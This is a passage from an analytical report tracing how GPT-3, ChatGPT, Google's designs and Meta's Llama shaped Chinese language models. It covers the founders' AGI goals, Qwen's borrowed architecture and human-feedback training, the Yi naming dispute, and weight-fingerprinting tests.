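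Companies outside China were also building large models. Last Week in AI reports that Naver in South Korea built one with 204 billion parameters, AI21 Labs in Israel built one with 178 billion, and Nvidia and Microsoft worked together on another. This spread across countries suggests that the developers were all responding to the same event, and makes it unlikely that a Chinese policy was the main cause of the surge.

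Chinese labs could also have been responding to cheaper chips and better software. Rethink Priorities studied nine models similar to GPT-3 and found that open-source tools and publicity about GPT-3's abilities had both sped up development, and that access to compute was a significant barrier. But software alone is a poor explanation for the timing. Nvidia published its code for training very large language models in September 2019, and no Chinese lab used it to build anything of comparable size in the eight months before GPT-3.

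A demonstration could change plans within months, but producing a model as good as GPT-3 took much longer. Tsinghua KEG conceived GLM-130B in December 2021 and at first found no organisation willing to sponsor such a large project and let the team give the model away. A first attempt in January 2022 ran into failing hardware, unstable training and many software bugs. The team found that training a model with 100 billion parameters was very different from training one with 10 billion. In April, Zhipu agreed to pay for the compute, and the full run began in May.

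By early July GLM-130B scored 44.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, which was 0.9 points above GPT-3. It scored 80.2% on a test of predicting the last word of an English passage, against GPT-3's 76.2%. A Chinese model had therefore taken 25 months from GPT-3's publication to match it in both compute and English test results. Meta, which had much more money, had taken 23 months to produce OPT-175B. This suggests that the delay had more to do with the difficulty of the work than with any weakness particular to China.

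### Whose designs they used

GPT-3's influence is clearest in the dense models. PanGu-α, like GPT-3, is a Transformer that predicts each token from the ones before it, although Huawei added a layer at the top to direct the prediction. Zeng and colleagues also followed OpenAI in training a separate program to score web pages and discarding the worst. They tested the smaller versions few-shot, as OpenAI had tested GPT-3, by putting a few worked examples of a task before a question and leaving the model's parameters unchanged. With this approach, developers did not have to train a separate version of the model for each task.

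Inspur did not take the design on trust. Wu and colleagues trained two models with 13 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. One could look only at earlier words, as GPT-3 does, and the other could look in both directions within the opening part of a text. They then compared average scores on a set of Chinese language tasks:

| Design | No extra training | After training on each task |
|---|---|---|
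| Earlier words only, as in GPT-3 | 56.9 | 69.1 |
| Both directions within the opening text | 55.8 | 72.7 |

Inspur chose GPT-3's design for Yuan, its model with 245 billion parameters. The design performed slightly better than the alternative without extra training and clearly worse with it, but training a model of that size separately for each task would have cost too much. Although Inspur had its own evidence for the choice, that choice made sense only because the company wanted to use Yuan the way people used GPT-3.

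The sparse models drew more on Google's work than on GPT-3. Google researchers described a mixture-of-experts layer for language models in 2017 and published two much larger systems, GShard in June 2020 and the Switch Transformer in January 2021. Wu and colleagues list M6 and Wu Dao alongside these two. In 2022, Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab used the same approach to train BaGuaLu, a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, on a Chinese supercomputer. Without GPT-3, Google's papers would still have shown Chinese labs how to reach a trillion parameters, but the labs might have been slower to try, because GPT-3 made size look useful for general tasks.

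Baidu and Tsinghua also had their own designs. ERNIE 3.0 and Titan continued a line Baidu began before GPT-3. They have a large shared network with two smaller ones on top, one for understanding text and one for writing it. Baidu trained them on ordinary text and on a knowledge graph, a database of facts about how things are related. After GPT-3, Baidu mainly made the models larger, going from roughly 300 million parameters in ERNIE 2.0 to 260 billion in Titan.

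Tsinghua's GLM design combined BERT's approach with GPT's. During training it learns to fill in hidden stretches of text, as BERT does with single words, but it generates them one token at a time, as GPT does. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was one of its inventors. The developers of GLM-130B reported that it beat Titan by 24% on seven Chinese tests, with half as many parameters. They ran this comparison themselves, and it does not show whether the design, the data or the amount of training made the difference. Still, GLM is hard to describe as a copy of GPT-3, even though rivalling GPT-3 was a major reason for building it.

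### Tang's earlier plans

Tang's interview also contains the best evidence against a large role for GPT-3. He said he had the idea for Wu Dao in 2018, two years before GPT-3, and wanted to train a model on all the world's data. There is no strong reason to doubt him, since Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT both appeared that year and an ambitious researcher could have seen where they might lead.

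But by Tang's account, carrying out the idea took a team of more than 100 people and a national supercomputer, and the official project began only in the autumn of 2020. BAAI was new in 2018, so setting up the institute may explain some of the delay. Even so, the project started within months of GPT-3 after a two-year wait, which suggests that OpenAI's result helped Tang win the support he needed. He might well have won it later without GPT-3.

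Tang also said that his team already had mixture-of-experts code when Google published its work "last year", and that the team lost its chance to publish because of Google's paper. He was speaking in 2021, so he probably meant GShard. If so, the team was preparing for very large models by June 2020, within weeks of GPT-3 and before Wu Dao officially began, which would be real evidence of independent ambition. If he was speaking loosely and meant the Switch Transformer, the code could date from the autumn of 2020 and would be much weaker evidence. The public record does not establish when the code was written, because the team did not release its software, FastMoE, until March 2021.

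Either date is well after Google's first paper on the method, so Tang's team could have been independent only in scaling it up. FastMoE was a useful contribution of a different kind. Tang said it ran much faster than Google's version, and his team published the code for anyone to use.

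## Did Chinese start-ups take the goal of general AI from OpenAI?

Most of China's well-known AI start-ups appeared within months of ChatGPT's release, and several of their founders have named AGI as their goal. Some had wanted something similar for years, so OpenAI probably did less to give them the goal than to convince them that large language models were the way to reach it and that it was time to start. OpenAI's example did much less to persuade Chinese investors, who mostly preferred products to research until DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025.

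### Founders and founding dates

Only two of seven leading Chinese start-ups are older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

| Company | Founded | Founder and earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 2019 | Tang Jie, Tsinghua professor |
| MiniMax | late 2021 | Yan Junjie, executive at the image-recognition company SenseTime |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, head of the hedge fund High-Flyer |
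| Moonshot | 2023 | Yang Zhilin, researcher |
| Baichuan | 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan, head of the search engine Sogou |
| StepFun | 2023 | Jiang Daxin, Microsoft executive |
| 01.AI | 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee, investor and former head of Google China |

Founders may have had the goal of general AI long before they started their companies. Yang has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", according to *An anon asks the question*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. He founded Moonshot AI after ChatGPT came out, but he was already interested in large models. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* notes that he had worked at Google Brain and Meta AI and contributed to PanGu and Wu Dao. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, he said that scaling was the only thing that had truly worked in 70 or 80 years of AI research. He could have learned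 that at Google as easily as from OpenAI.

MiniMax is harder to classify. Yan has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Chinese Communists' gruelling retreat of the 1930s, but that does not show what he wanted in 2021. Judging by their timing, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI look more like responses to ChatGPT. 01.AI has since backed away from building its own large general-purpose models, which a company devoted to AGI would be unlikely to do.

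### How Tang Jie's goal grew

Zhipu has the best claim to having had the goal before ChatGPT. In a speech at a Beijing summit in January 2026, Tang said that he and his colleagues began asking in 2019 whether machines could "truly think, even just a little bit, like humans" (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). He recalled that his lab had been doing well in knowledge graphs but paused that work and moved everyone to large models. BAAI's aim of building AGI also predates ChatGPT.

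Tang's slides suggest that his goal became more ambitious. His 2024 presentation showed two of his forecasts side by side. In 2019, he expected AI to pass human level within 5 to 20 years on cognitive problems that a computational model could describe. In 2023, he gave the same range for AI that would teach itself, surpass people across general problems and become superintelligent. GPT-3 and ChatGPT both came out between the two forecasts.

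In *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive Intelligence in the Age of Large Models"), a 2023 presentation, Tang wrote that OpenAI had led research on AGI. He also gave a ten-year plan, and its first goal was to "align with OpenAI" within a year by matching ChatGPT's functions with entirely Chinese-owned technology. Original research would follow by the third year and cooperation between people and AI by the fifth. The goal for the tenth year was AGI, including machines with a rudimentary consciousness.

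The same presentation includes a diagram of a five-year plan that Tang dates to 2019, and the plan includes a very large pretrained model. The diagram also shows GLM-130B and ChatGLM, which his group built in 2022 and 2023, so he must have redrawn it later, which makes it weaker evidence of what he planned in 2019.

Still, Tang's interest in machine thought had sources outside OpenAI. His slides draw on the psychological theory that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate, and on a theory of consciousness that he was writing about in 2020. He seems to have had his own long-standing interest in humanlike machines and to have taken from OpenAI the approach to building them, along with some of its vocabulary about safety. By 2024 he was listing "superalignment" among his research aims, a term OpenAI had used the year before for its work on controlling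 AI that is smarter than people.

### Why a hedge fund bought 10,000 chips

The evidence on DeepSeek's founder is better because he spent a lot of money before ChatGPT existed. His fund, High-Flyer, uses AI to trade. Yu (2023) interviewed him for *The Madness of High-Flyer* in May 2023, soon after the fund announced that it would build large models.

By Liang's account, High-Flyer had 100 graphics chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Its first supercomputer, Firefly I, cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 chips. In 2021 the fund invested in Firefly II, which cost a billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, more than all but a few Chinese companies had.

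Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He compared it to a family buying a piano because they can afford one and are eager to play. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) also describes the purchases as part of an AI side project. High-Flyer could afford them, since the money it managed reached 100 billion yuan in 2021.

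OpenAI had some influence on Liang, but his interest in AI began earlier. As a student in 2008, he was convinced that AI would change the world. He told Yu that the great shock for insiders was AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, and that ChatGPT mostly impressed outsiders. But he also said that GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a lot of compute. High-Flyer's chip purchases are consistent with both his early interest and GPT-3's influence. Its stock of chips grew tenfold in the four years before GPT-3, and tenfold again in about two years around and after its release.

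High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could have done the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in about three days at 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. Yet the firm did not announce a move into large models until April 2023. Liang said he started hiring for the project at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. He may have been heading that way already, but ChatGPT seems to have determined when he started.

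GPT-3 may have mattered more to DeepSeek than ChatGPT did, because American export controls began a month before ChatGPT came out. A fund that waited for ChatGPT before buying chips would have had to use the slower version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If GPT-3 prompted even part of the 2021 purchase, it helped DeepSeek get hardware that later Chinese start-ups could not easily buy.

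### Why Liang wanted to stop following

In May 2023 Liang was still partly a follower. "We're going to do AGI," he told Yu, but he also planned to replicate GPT-4 while studying how it worked. He expected both big companies and start-ups to have their own language models within about a year, since OpenAI was leading the way and the methods were based on published papers and code. He said replication was cheap because it took only a few training runs, while research cost more because it required many experiments and comparisons.

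Yu interviewed Liang again in July 2024, after DeepSeek had released a model with a new internal design. In ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek*, Liang argued that copying the design of Meta's Llama was reasonable for a company that wanted to launch a product quickly, but that DeepSeek was aiming for AGI and so had to find designs that got more out of limited resources. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. Their model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and it doubled again because their models learned less from the same data.

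People often said that China was a year or two behind the United States, but Liang thought "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". Unless that changed, he believed, China would always be a follower. He thought Chinese companies had grown used to waiting for better technology from abroad and then making money from applications, and that China should contribute as it grew richer.

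He also had a practical reason. He argued that Nvidia's lead came from a whole Western community of engineers and companies that could see the next generation of technology coming, and that Chinese chipmakers struggled partly because they got this information second-hand. Someone in China therefore had to work at the frontier, even if following was cheaper for any one company.

Liang thought Chinese AI firms had plenty of capital but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. DeepSeek's own constraint was the ban on advanced chips. Eighteen months later Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, said that Chinese teams could usually work something out within months once somebody had proved it possible, but ChinaTalk quotes him as doubting that enough people were willing to take very risky bets. Liang had an interest in portraying his rivals as imitators,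 since it helped him recruit. Yao had no such stake in DeepSeek's image, yet he agreed with Liang about the main weakness.

If Liang took the goal of general AI from OpenAI, he left out its founders' concern for safety. DeepSeek's mission statement includes the phrase "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity", and ChinaTalk points out that it mentions neither safety nor the stakes for humanity. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyzes leaked minutes from a four-hour meeting with investors in 2026, found that the dangers of AGI never came up.

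### Who would pay for AGI?

Chinese founders could have picked up the goal of AGI from many places. Researchers were using the term more than a decade before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and DeepMind's founders set out to build general intelligence in 2010. In China, Zhu Song-Chun, a critic of relying on large language models, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* treats general AI as a key strategic goal in both China and the United States, and describes a lively debate over how to reach it.

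Finding someone to pay for it was harder. Liang cited OpenAI as a precedent, telling Yu that its early backers had put in money because they wanted to, without thinking about returns. But the venture capitalists he approached in 2023 needed to sell their stakes eventually and wanted products soon, so he expected little from them and relied on High-Flyer.

ChatGPT may even have discouraged some Chinese investors. Liang recalled in 2024 that investors and large companies had thought the gap too big to close and had turned to applications. In *Topology of "China AI"*, an interview by the writer Afra, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company similarly said that OpenAI's level seemed out of reach, so investors looked for second-best approaches.

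By early 2025, Zhipu had received $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, and Moonshot had received $1 billion from Alibaba, according to ChinaTalk. These are large sums for young companies, and it is hard to imagine Moonshot raising so much without ChatGPT. But Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI, and no major Chinese start-up was valued above $3.3 billion, except possibly DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. Chinese venture capital was weak in general at the time, so doubts about AGI explain only part of the difference.

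Some people in China changed their minds only when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, succeeded more than two years after ChatGPT's release. The investor Zhu Xiaohu had called believers in AGI delusional in 2024, but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". The engineer Afra interviewed thought DeepSeek had mainly changed the industry's confidence. Before that, the senior professors he knew had despaired of closing the gap in software within a year or two.

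In 2026 DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang repeatedly told investors he remained committed to AGI. Sinocism (2026) puts the round at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which Liang supplied 20 billion. Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. DeepSeek was valued at about $54 billion before the investment, more than 16 times the highest valuation among its rivals a year or so earlier.

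These investors do not necessarily believe in AGI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) attributes the valuation to DeepSeek's status as a national champion and to an expectation that the state will support it. The state's AI investment fund supplied only a billion yuan, or about 0.24% of the company at that valuation, and Liang told investors that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed, though they may reasonably doubt him.

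### Alibaba and the stock market

Large companies began talking about AGI later than the start-ups did. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI" (Fortune, 2025). The company planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on computing infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. Wu gave a commercial reason. He expected AGI to have over 80% of human capabilities, and since wages make up about half of the world's output, he thought it would create the largest industry in the world.

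Zhang (2025), in *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point*, reported that by September 2025 Wu saw AGI as a step towards artificial superintelligence and would spend more than the 380 billion yuan. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) describes a three-phase path from general intelligence, through systems that act on their own, to systems that improve themselves. Wu also predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would survive worldwide, which also served to promote Alibaba's own.

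Wu's definition of AGI is close to the one in OpenAI's Charter, but the timing of his February statement suggests that DeepSeek was a more immediate influence. He made it a month after DeepSeek released R1 and more than two years after ChatGPT came out. Alibaba was already investing heavily in Moonshot and Qwen by then, so DeepSeek probably made it easier to announce an existing ambition to shareholders.

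In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said that meeting delivery requirements took up the vast majority of his team's compute, whereas he thought American labs put a huge share of theirs into research on the next generation of models. ChinaTalk's translation suggests that he attributed the difference more to resources than to preference.

Zhipu and MiniMax both raised money from the public by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Shortly after Zhipu's listing, Tang helped host that month's summit, which Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) describes as a meeting on the development of AGI. The listings show that ordinary shareholders were willing to invest in Chinese model developers, but they are weak evidence that those shareholders wanted AGI, since both companies also sold products.

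### How many people believe in it?

Some observers see little real belief in AGI in China. The engineer in Afra's interview could name only Liang as truly committed to it. Afra suspected that other founders used the term because it brought prestige and government subsidies. The engineer agreed completely, but she had suggested the idea in her question, and he is one anonymous person. ChinaTalk gives some support to his view of Liang, whom it also found unusually sincere in his convictions among China's technology leaders.

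Other leaders have been openly doubtful. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* found that members of a large online community devoted to the "way to AGI" were more attached to Silicon Valley than to AGI itself, and that they overwhelmingly cited American and other Western sources. This fits the view that many Chinese developers adopted the term along with the rest of the American discussion about AI.

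The government's use of the term is ambiguous too. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for developing "通用人工智能". The phrase can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI, and the party's newspaper later explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task. A later policy text, quoted in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls for exploring pathways to AGI but lists this alongside robots, swarm intelligence and other fields. ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic in early 2025 and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government.

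The differences between the countries can also look larger than they are. Asia Society reports that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. OpenAI also defines AGI in terms of work. A lab can pursue that kind of AGI through a series of useful products, and its founder doesn't have to believe in a godlike AI.

OpenAI could have influenced even insincere founders, because someone who talks about AGI only to attract recruits or subsidies still benefits if OpenAI has made the goal respectable. But this influence probably did less for Chinese AI than Liang's chips, which he was buying by the thousand before GPT-3.

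## Which American labs supplied the designs, code and weights?

A Chinese lab building a chatbot in 2023 could find most of the techniques it needed in published research. Google invented more of them than any other company. Meta combined them in LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, and released the weights to researchers in February 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic contributed the most to the methods for the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

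### Where the parts came from

The table covers the main parts of Chinese language models from 2023 and 2024. "Attention" is the part of a Transformer that lets each token use information from other tokens.

| Part | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a passage in parallel | Google, 2017 |
| Decoder pretraining | Teaches the network to predict each token from the earlier ones | OpenAI's GPT models, from 2018 |
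| Pre-normalisation | Rescales the numbers entering each layer, which keeps training stable | Several groups |
| RMSNorm | Does that rescaling more cheaply | University of Edinburgh, 2019 |
| Gated activation (SwiGLU) | Lets one set of signals control how much of another passes through | Google, 2020 |
| Rotary embeddings | Record each token's position by rotating its numbers | Zhuiyi Technology, China, 2021 |
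| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory by letting parts of the attention step share stored data | Google, 2023 |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token to only a few sub-networks | Google, 2017 |
| LLaMA design | Combines several of these parts in a tested whole | Meta, 2023 |
| Scaling laws | Predict how error falls with size, data and compute | Baidu, 2017; OpenAI, 2020 |
| Chinchilla result | Divides a compute budget between size and data | DeepMind, 2022 |
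| PyTorch | Provides the basic software for building and training networks | Meta |
| Megatron | Splits a large model across many chips | Nvidia |
| DeepSpeed | Reduces the memory that each chip needs | Microsoft |
| Training from human feedback | Rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 |
| PPO | Moves a model towards higher-scoring answers in small, safe steps | OpenAI, 2017 |
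| Preference-model pretraining | Gives the scoring model practice on a large set of comparisons | Anthropic |

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models, traced the changes from the original Transformer to Llama 2 and found that Meta had invented none of them.

Credit for some parts is hard to assign. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) credits GPT-3 for pre-normalisation. EleutherAI credits several groups, including one of Chinese academics and Microsoft researchers in Beijing, and adds that the inventors of the Transformer had already used the technique without reporting it consistently. A Chinese company invented rotary embeddings, EleutherAI helped popularise them in the West, Meta took them from one of EleutherAI's models, and Chinese labs then used them in models patterned on Meta's.

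The mixture-of-experts design also now has both American and Chinese sources. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits DeepSeek with popularising large models of this kind, but not with introducing the design. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), from the start-up 01.AI, cites both Google's Switch Transformer and DeepSeek's version.

### DeepMind's correction to OpenAI's scaling law

In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that OpenAI's advice to favour larger models left those models short of data. For a given compute budget, a smaller model trained on more text did better. Touvron and colleagues give the example of a model with 10 billion parameters, for which DeepMind recommended 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. With N parameters and 20N tokens, the usual approximation becomes:

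training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

By this rule, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a model with about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, on a trillion tokens, more than three times as much text. A developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text, whereas OpenAI had recommended five times as many parameters and twice as much text.

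DeepMind's Chinchilla rule gets the most out of a training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. Meta therefore trained its 7-billion-parameter model on more data than the rule recommends, a trillion tokens or about 150 per parameter, and found that the model kept improving as training continued.

Chinese labs followed Meta's example. 01.AI explained in *Yi* (2024) that it had trained a 34-billion-parameter model on 3.1 trillion tokens, about three times the amount it considered optimal, so that a compressed version would fit on a consumer graphics card. Alibaba trained its first 7-billion-parameter Qwen on more than 300 tokens per parameter. OpenAI had helped persuade developers that scale was worth paying for, but by 2023 they were getting their advice on how to spend the money from DeepMind and Meta.

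### Alibaba's first Qwen, part by part

The first Qwen models came out in 2023. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) were unusually open about having adopted LLaMA's approach and then modified it.

| Part | Source | What Alibaba did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | LLaMA | Used the same numbers for its 7- and 14-billion-parameter models as Meta had for 7 and 13 billion |
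| Normalisation | LLaMA | No change |
| Gated activation | Google, through LLaMA | No change, including the width of the inner layer |
| Rotary embeddings | Zhuiyi, through Google and Meta | Stored one set of numbers more precisely |
| Biases (constants that a layer adds) | Google's PaLM, which left them out | Left most out but added some in the attention step |
| Vocabulary | OpenAI's, from its tiktoken software | Added Chinese and other words, reaching about 152,000 tokens |
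| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | AdamW, from the University of Freiburg | No change, with the main settings that Meta used |
| Attention software | FlashAttention, from Stanford | No change |
| Training text | Alibaba's own collection | Gathered and filtered up to 3 trillion tokens |
| Conversation format | OpenAI's ChatML | No change |
| Human feedback | OpenAI and Anthropic | Hired its own annotators and chose its own settings |

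Bai and colleagues list rotary embeddings, normalisation and the activation function among their modifications, but LLaMA already had all three. The clearest changes to the network were the attention biases and the vocabulary. They cite Su Jianlin, the lead inventor of rotary embeddings, for the biases, so this change to an American design came from another Chinese engineer.

Alibaba did more original work on long texts. It had trained Qwen on passages of 2,048 tokens. On passages eight times as long, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from about 4 to 2,645. Alibaba cut this to 5.7 without further training by using a slightly extended version of a technique published by bloc97, a pseudonymous internet user. It then reached 4.3 by rescaling the attention step, another of Su's ideas, and limiting how much earlier text each layer could use.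 It set shorter limits for the lower layers because it had noticed that they handled long texts less well.

Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen, which borrowed LLaMA's design, has the same number of layers and the same width as Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Meta trained its model on 1 trillion tokens, and Alibaba used 3 trillion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, LLaMA scored 47.7% and Qwen scored 66.3%. On C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, LLaMA scored 31.8% and Qwen scored 72.1%. Some of the gain may come from instructions and answers that Alibaba mixed into the pretraining text. The architectures are so similar that they can explain very little of it, so borrowing LLaMA's design did not determine how good a Chinese model could be.

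Alibaba was still using the borrowed design more than a year later. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) lists the same activation function, normalisation, rotary embeddings and attention biases, along with Google's grouped-query attention, which Alibaba had since added.

### Training from human feedback

Qwen drew most heavily on OpenAI's work for its training as an assistant. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described learning from human preferences in a 2017 paper. OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-3 in a paper in early 2022, and that work led to ChatGPT. Bai and colleagues, who developed Qwen, said they followed both papers.

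Alibaba first had people write example conversations and trained Qwen to imitate them. It then built a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Following Anthropic, it trained the reward model on a large set of comparisons, then refined it on a smaller, better set in which annotators judged Qwen's answers. In the last stage, Qwen generated two answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted Qwen to score higher. A penalty kept Qwen from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, since a model can otherwise learn to give bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

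The refining stage raised the reward model's accuracy on Alibaba's main set of comparisons from 62.7% to 74.8%, but accuracy on Anthropic's fell slightly, from 76.5% to 74.0%. This suggests that Alibaba could import the method but had to collect its own preference data.

To test the result, three annotators ranked answers to 300 Chinese instructions. They clearly preferred the version trained with human feedback to versions trained only to imitate examples, although GPT-4 still ranked higher.

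Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, gave Chinese labs an alternative to PPO. It keeps the central idea of OpenAI's method, learning from pairs of answers that people have compared, but it is simpler because it trains the model directly on those comparisons and needs no separate reward model. 01.AI built software for it, and Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) cites it.

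### How Llama's weights spread

Some Chinese developers used Meta's weights as well as its design. Cui, Yang and Yao did so within two months of LLaMA's release (*Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, 2023).

Meta's LLaMA could barely write Chinese. Its vocabulary had fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and it encoded each of the others as three or four tokens. Cui and colleagues trained a Chinese vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and merged it with LLaMA's, which cut one example sentence from 35 tokens to 16. They then continued training the model on 20 to 120 gigabytes of Chinese text. They trained only the token embedding tables and small add-on matrices, which made up 2% to 6% of the parameters, and froze the rest of Meta's weights.

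The work took at most 48 chips, whereas Meta had used 2,048 more powerful ones for about three weeks to train its largest LLaMA. Other Chinese developers did much the same with later models. *Ziya2* (2023), for example, describes a model built on Llama 2 with about 7,400 Chinese tokens added to its vocabulary.

Weights also came from outside the United States. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) describes a Chinese-language version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral. Adding Chinese tokens to Mixtral's vocabulary made it more efficient at processing Chinese text but did not improve its performance in Chinese or English.

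NBR's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* reports that some of China's most dynamic AI companies were using Llama 2 and Llama 3 by 2024, while Baidu and other large platforms relied on their own models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese developers had adopted American open models extensively and kept taking them up after growth among American developers levelled off.

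### The dispute over Yi

In November 2023 a dispute arose over 01.AI's Yi-34B, which shared Llama's architecture but not its weights. 01.AI had just released the model and reached a valuation of $1 billion. A developer posting on Hugging Face as ehartford pointed out that the two architectures were identical except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors (blocks of numbers in the model). He asked the company to restore Meta's names so that software written for Llama would work with Yi.

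Richard Lin of 01.AI apologised, saying that the team had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* quotes the company as denying that it meant to hide the model's source. According to TechNode (2023), 01.AI also responded to the charge of copying Meta by saying that its design was based on the proven structure of OpenAI's GPT.

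Some Hugging Face users thought Yi had a legal problem. One argued that the Llama 2 licence covered Meta's code as well as its weights. On that reading, Yi was a derivative work, and any company with more than 700 million monthly users would need Meta's permission to use it. A contributor to Hugging Face's own software replied that its code for running Llama models did not fall under Meta's licence, so the new names would not bring Yi under that licence either.

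The dispute reached a wider audience in February 2024, when the New York Times reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training the system with new data. EleutherAI said the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. Meta had not published its training data or training code, so 01.AI had to produce both itself.

01.AI's technical report, published two weeks later, supports EleutherAI on the main point. The company wrote that it had trained Yi from scratch, using code that started from Meta's LLaMA implementation. Training a model with 34 billion parameters on 3.1 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, twice as much as GPT-3. A company that had taken Meta's weights would have had little reason to use so much compute. 01.AI seems to have been at fault mainly for giving Meta too little credit at the launch.

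### Testing for copied weights

Researchers can check such claims without trusting the developer. A layer's weights form a matrix whose singular values measure how strongly it amplifies different patterns in its input. Further training mostly changes the small singular values, so the large ones work as a fingerprint of the original pretraining. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) uses this to compute a score that is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

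Vicuna, a chatbot made from Llama 2, scored 0.98 for similarity to Llama 2, and a version of Llama 2 retrained on mathematics scored 0.95. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 0.00. In a related test, Yi-1.5, a later version of 01.AI's model, and InternLM2, from a Shanghai laboratory, also showed little similarity to Llama 2. 01.AI made Yi-1.5 by training Yi further, so Meta's fingerprint should have remained in Yi-1.5 if Yi had started from Meta's weights.

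The method is imperfect, since Meta's older OPT model scored 0.50 against Llama 2 although the two are unrelated. But *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) used a different measure on more than 110 pairs of models and also found that models with a shared base could be identified from their weights. In its examples, two sizes of Qwen2.5 had closely matching singular values, while Llama 3.1's differed from both.

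These tests help in judging a much-quoted warning. In March 2024 China's premier, Li Qiang, saw slides at BAAI with the claim that most Chinese language models were built on Llama, which showed "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". The South China Morning Post noticed that the slides carried the logo of Zhipu, which had its own GLM models and stood to gain if officials worried about its rivals' dependence. The claim may well be true of the models' design, and many of the 200 or so Chinese models then on the market may also have used Llama's weights, but at least some of the leading ones did not.

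Some Chinese companies also copied foreign models. Geopolitechs' *Five Real Problems of China's Large Language Model Industry* (2024) cites several unnamed people in the industry who told the magazine Caijing that the models ranked highest on leaderboards were the most likely to be repackaged foreign ones. It adds that many customers would not mind, and that the problem was companies insisting that such models were original.

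### Was Meta answering OpenAI?

OpenAI's indirect credit for Llama depends on why Meta built it. OpenAI's influence on Meta continued after OPT-175B, since Touvron and colleagues cited OpenAI's scaling laws in the Llama paper and compared Llama with GPT-3. But they also cited Google's PaLM and drew their main argument from DeepMind's Chinchilla.

Meta probably did not build the first LLaMA in response to ChatGPT. The training data included copies of Wikipedia from June to August 2022, at least three months before ChatGPT came out, and a team that started later would probably have used newer ones. ChatGPT could still have influenced Meta's decision in July 2023 to make Llama 2 free for commercial use, which mattered a great deal to Chinese companies, but the timing alone is not enough to establish Meta's motive.

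### What would be missing without OpenAI and Anthropic

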